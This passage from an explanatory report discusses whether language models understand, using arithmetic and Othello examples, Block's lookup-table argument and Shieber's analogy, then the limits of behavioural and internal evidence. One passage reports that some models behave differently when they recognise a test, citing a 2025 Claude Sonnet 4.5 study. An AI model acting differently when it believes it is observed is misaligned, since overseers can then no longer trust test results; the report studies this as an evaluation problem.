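The model was trained on only part of the 12,769 possible sums, but its method works for all of them. Few people would add numbers this way, which illustrates Block's point that an intelligent system needn't work as people do.

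The second level fits this report's terms less well, because it includes recalled facts such as the one about Michael Jordan. Tracking an Othello board is a better example of understanding, because the position is often new and the model has to update it after every move. Even a single task may combine several mechanisms, as adding 36 and 59 does.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Shieber describes the disagreement between Block and the defenders of Turing's test as one about whether intelligence is more like having a cold or being fluent in Italian. A pupil can fake a cold because a real one is caused by a germ that others can't see, but a pupil who speaks perfect Italian for an hour isn't faking, because speaking Italian that well is what fluency means.

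Understanding in this report's working sense is like speaking Italian, because any system that behaved in the right way would have it, including Block's table. Anyone who shares Block's intuition has reason to object to this. The objection matters little in practice, because the table can't exist and no tester sees all of a system's possible behaviour. A tester has a few hundred answers and wants to predict the rest, so the mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour. Two models might both score 95% on a set of multiplications, but the one with a general method is more likely to multiply longer numbers correctly than the one with a patchwork of rules. Test answers can also be unrepresentative, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests after researchers suppressed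 internal features linked to that recognition.

Internal evidence has its own limits. Outsiders can examine the activations of open models, but usually not those of the leading commercial ones. Researchers often trace a mechanism on a few prompts, and the model may use a different mechanism on others. They also rely on behaviour to interpret what they find. A set of features counts as a mechanism for addition only because it helps the model add correctly, and researchers have to test the model on new sums to find out how widely the mechanism applies.
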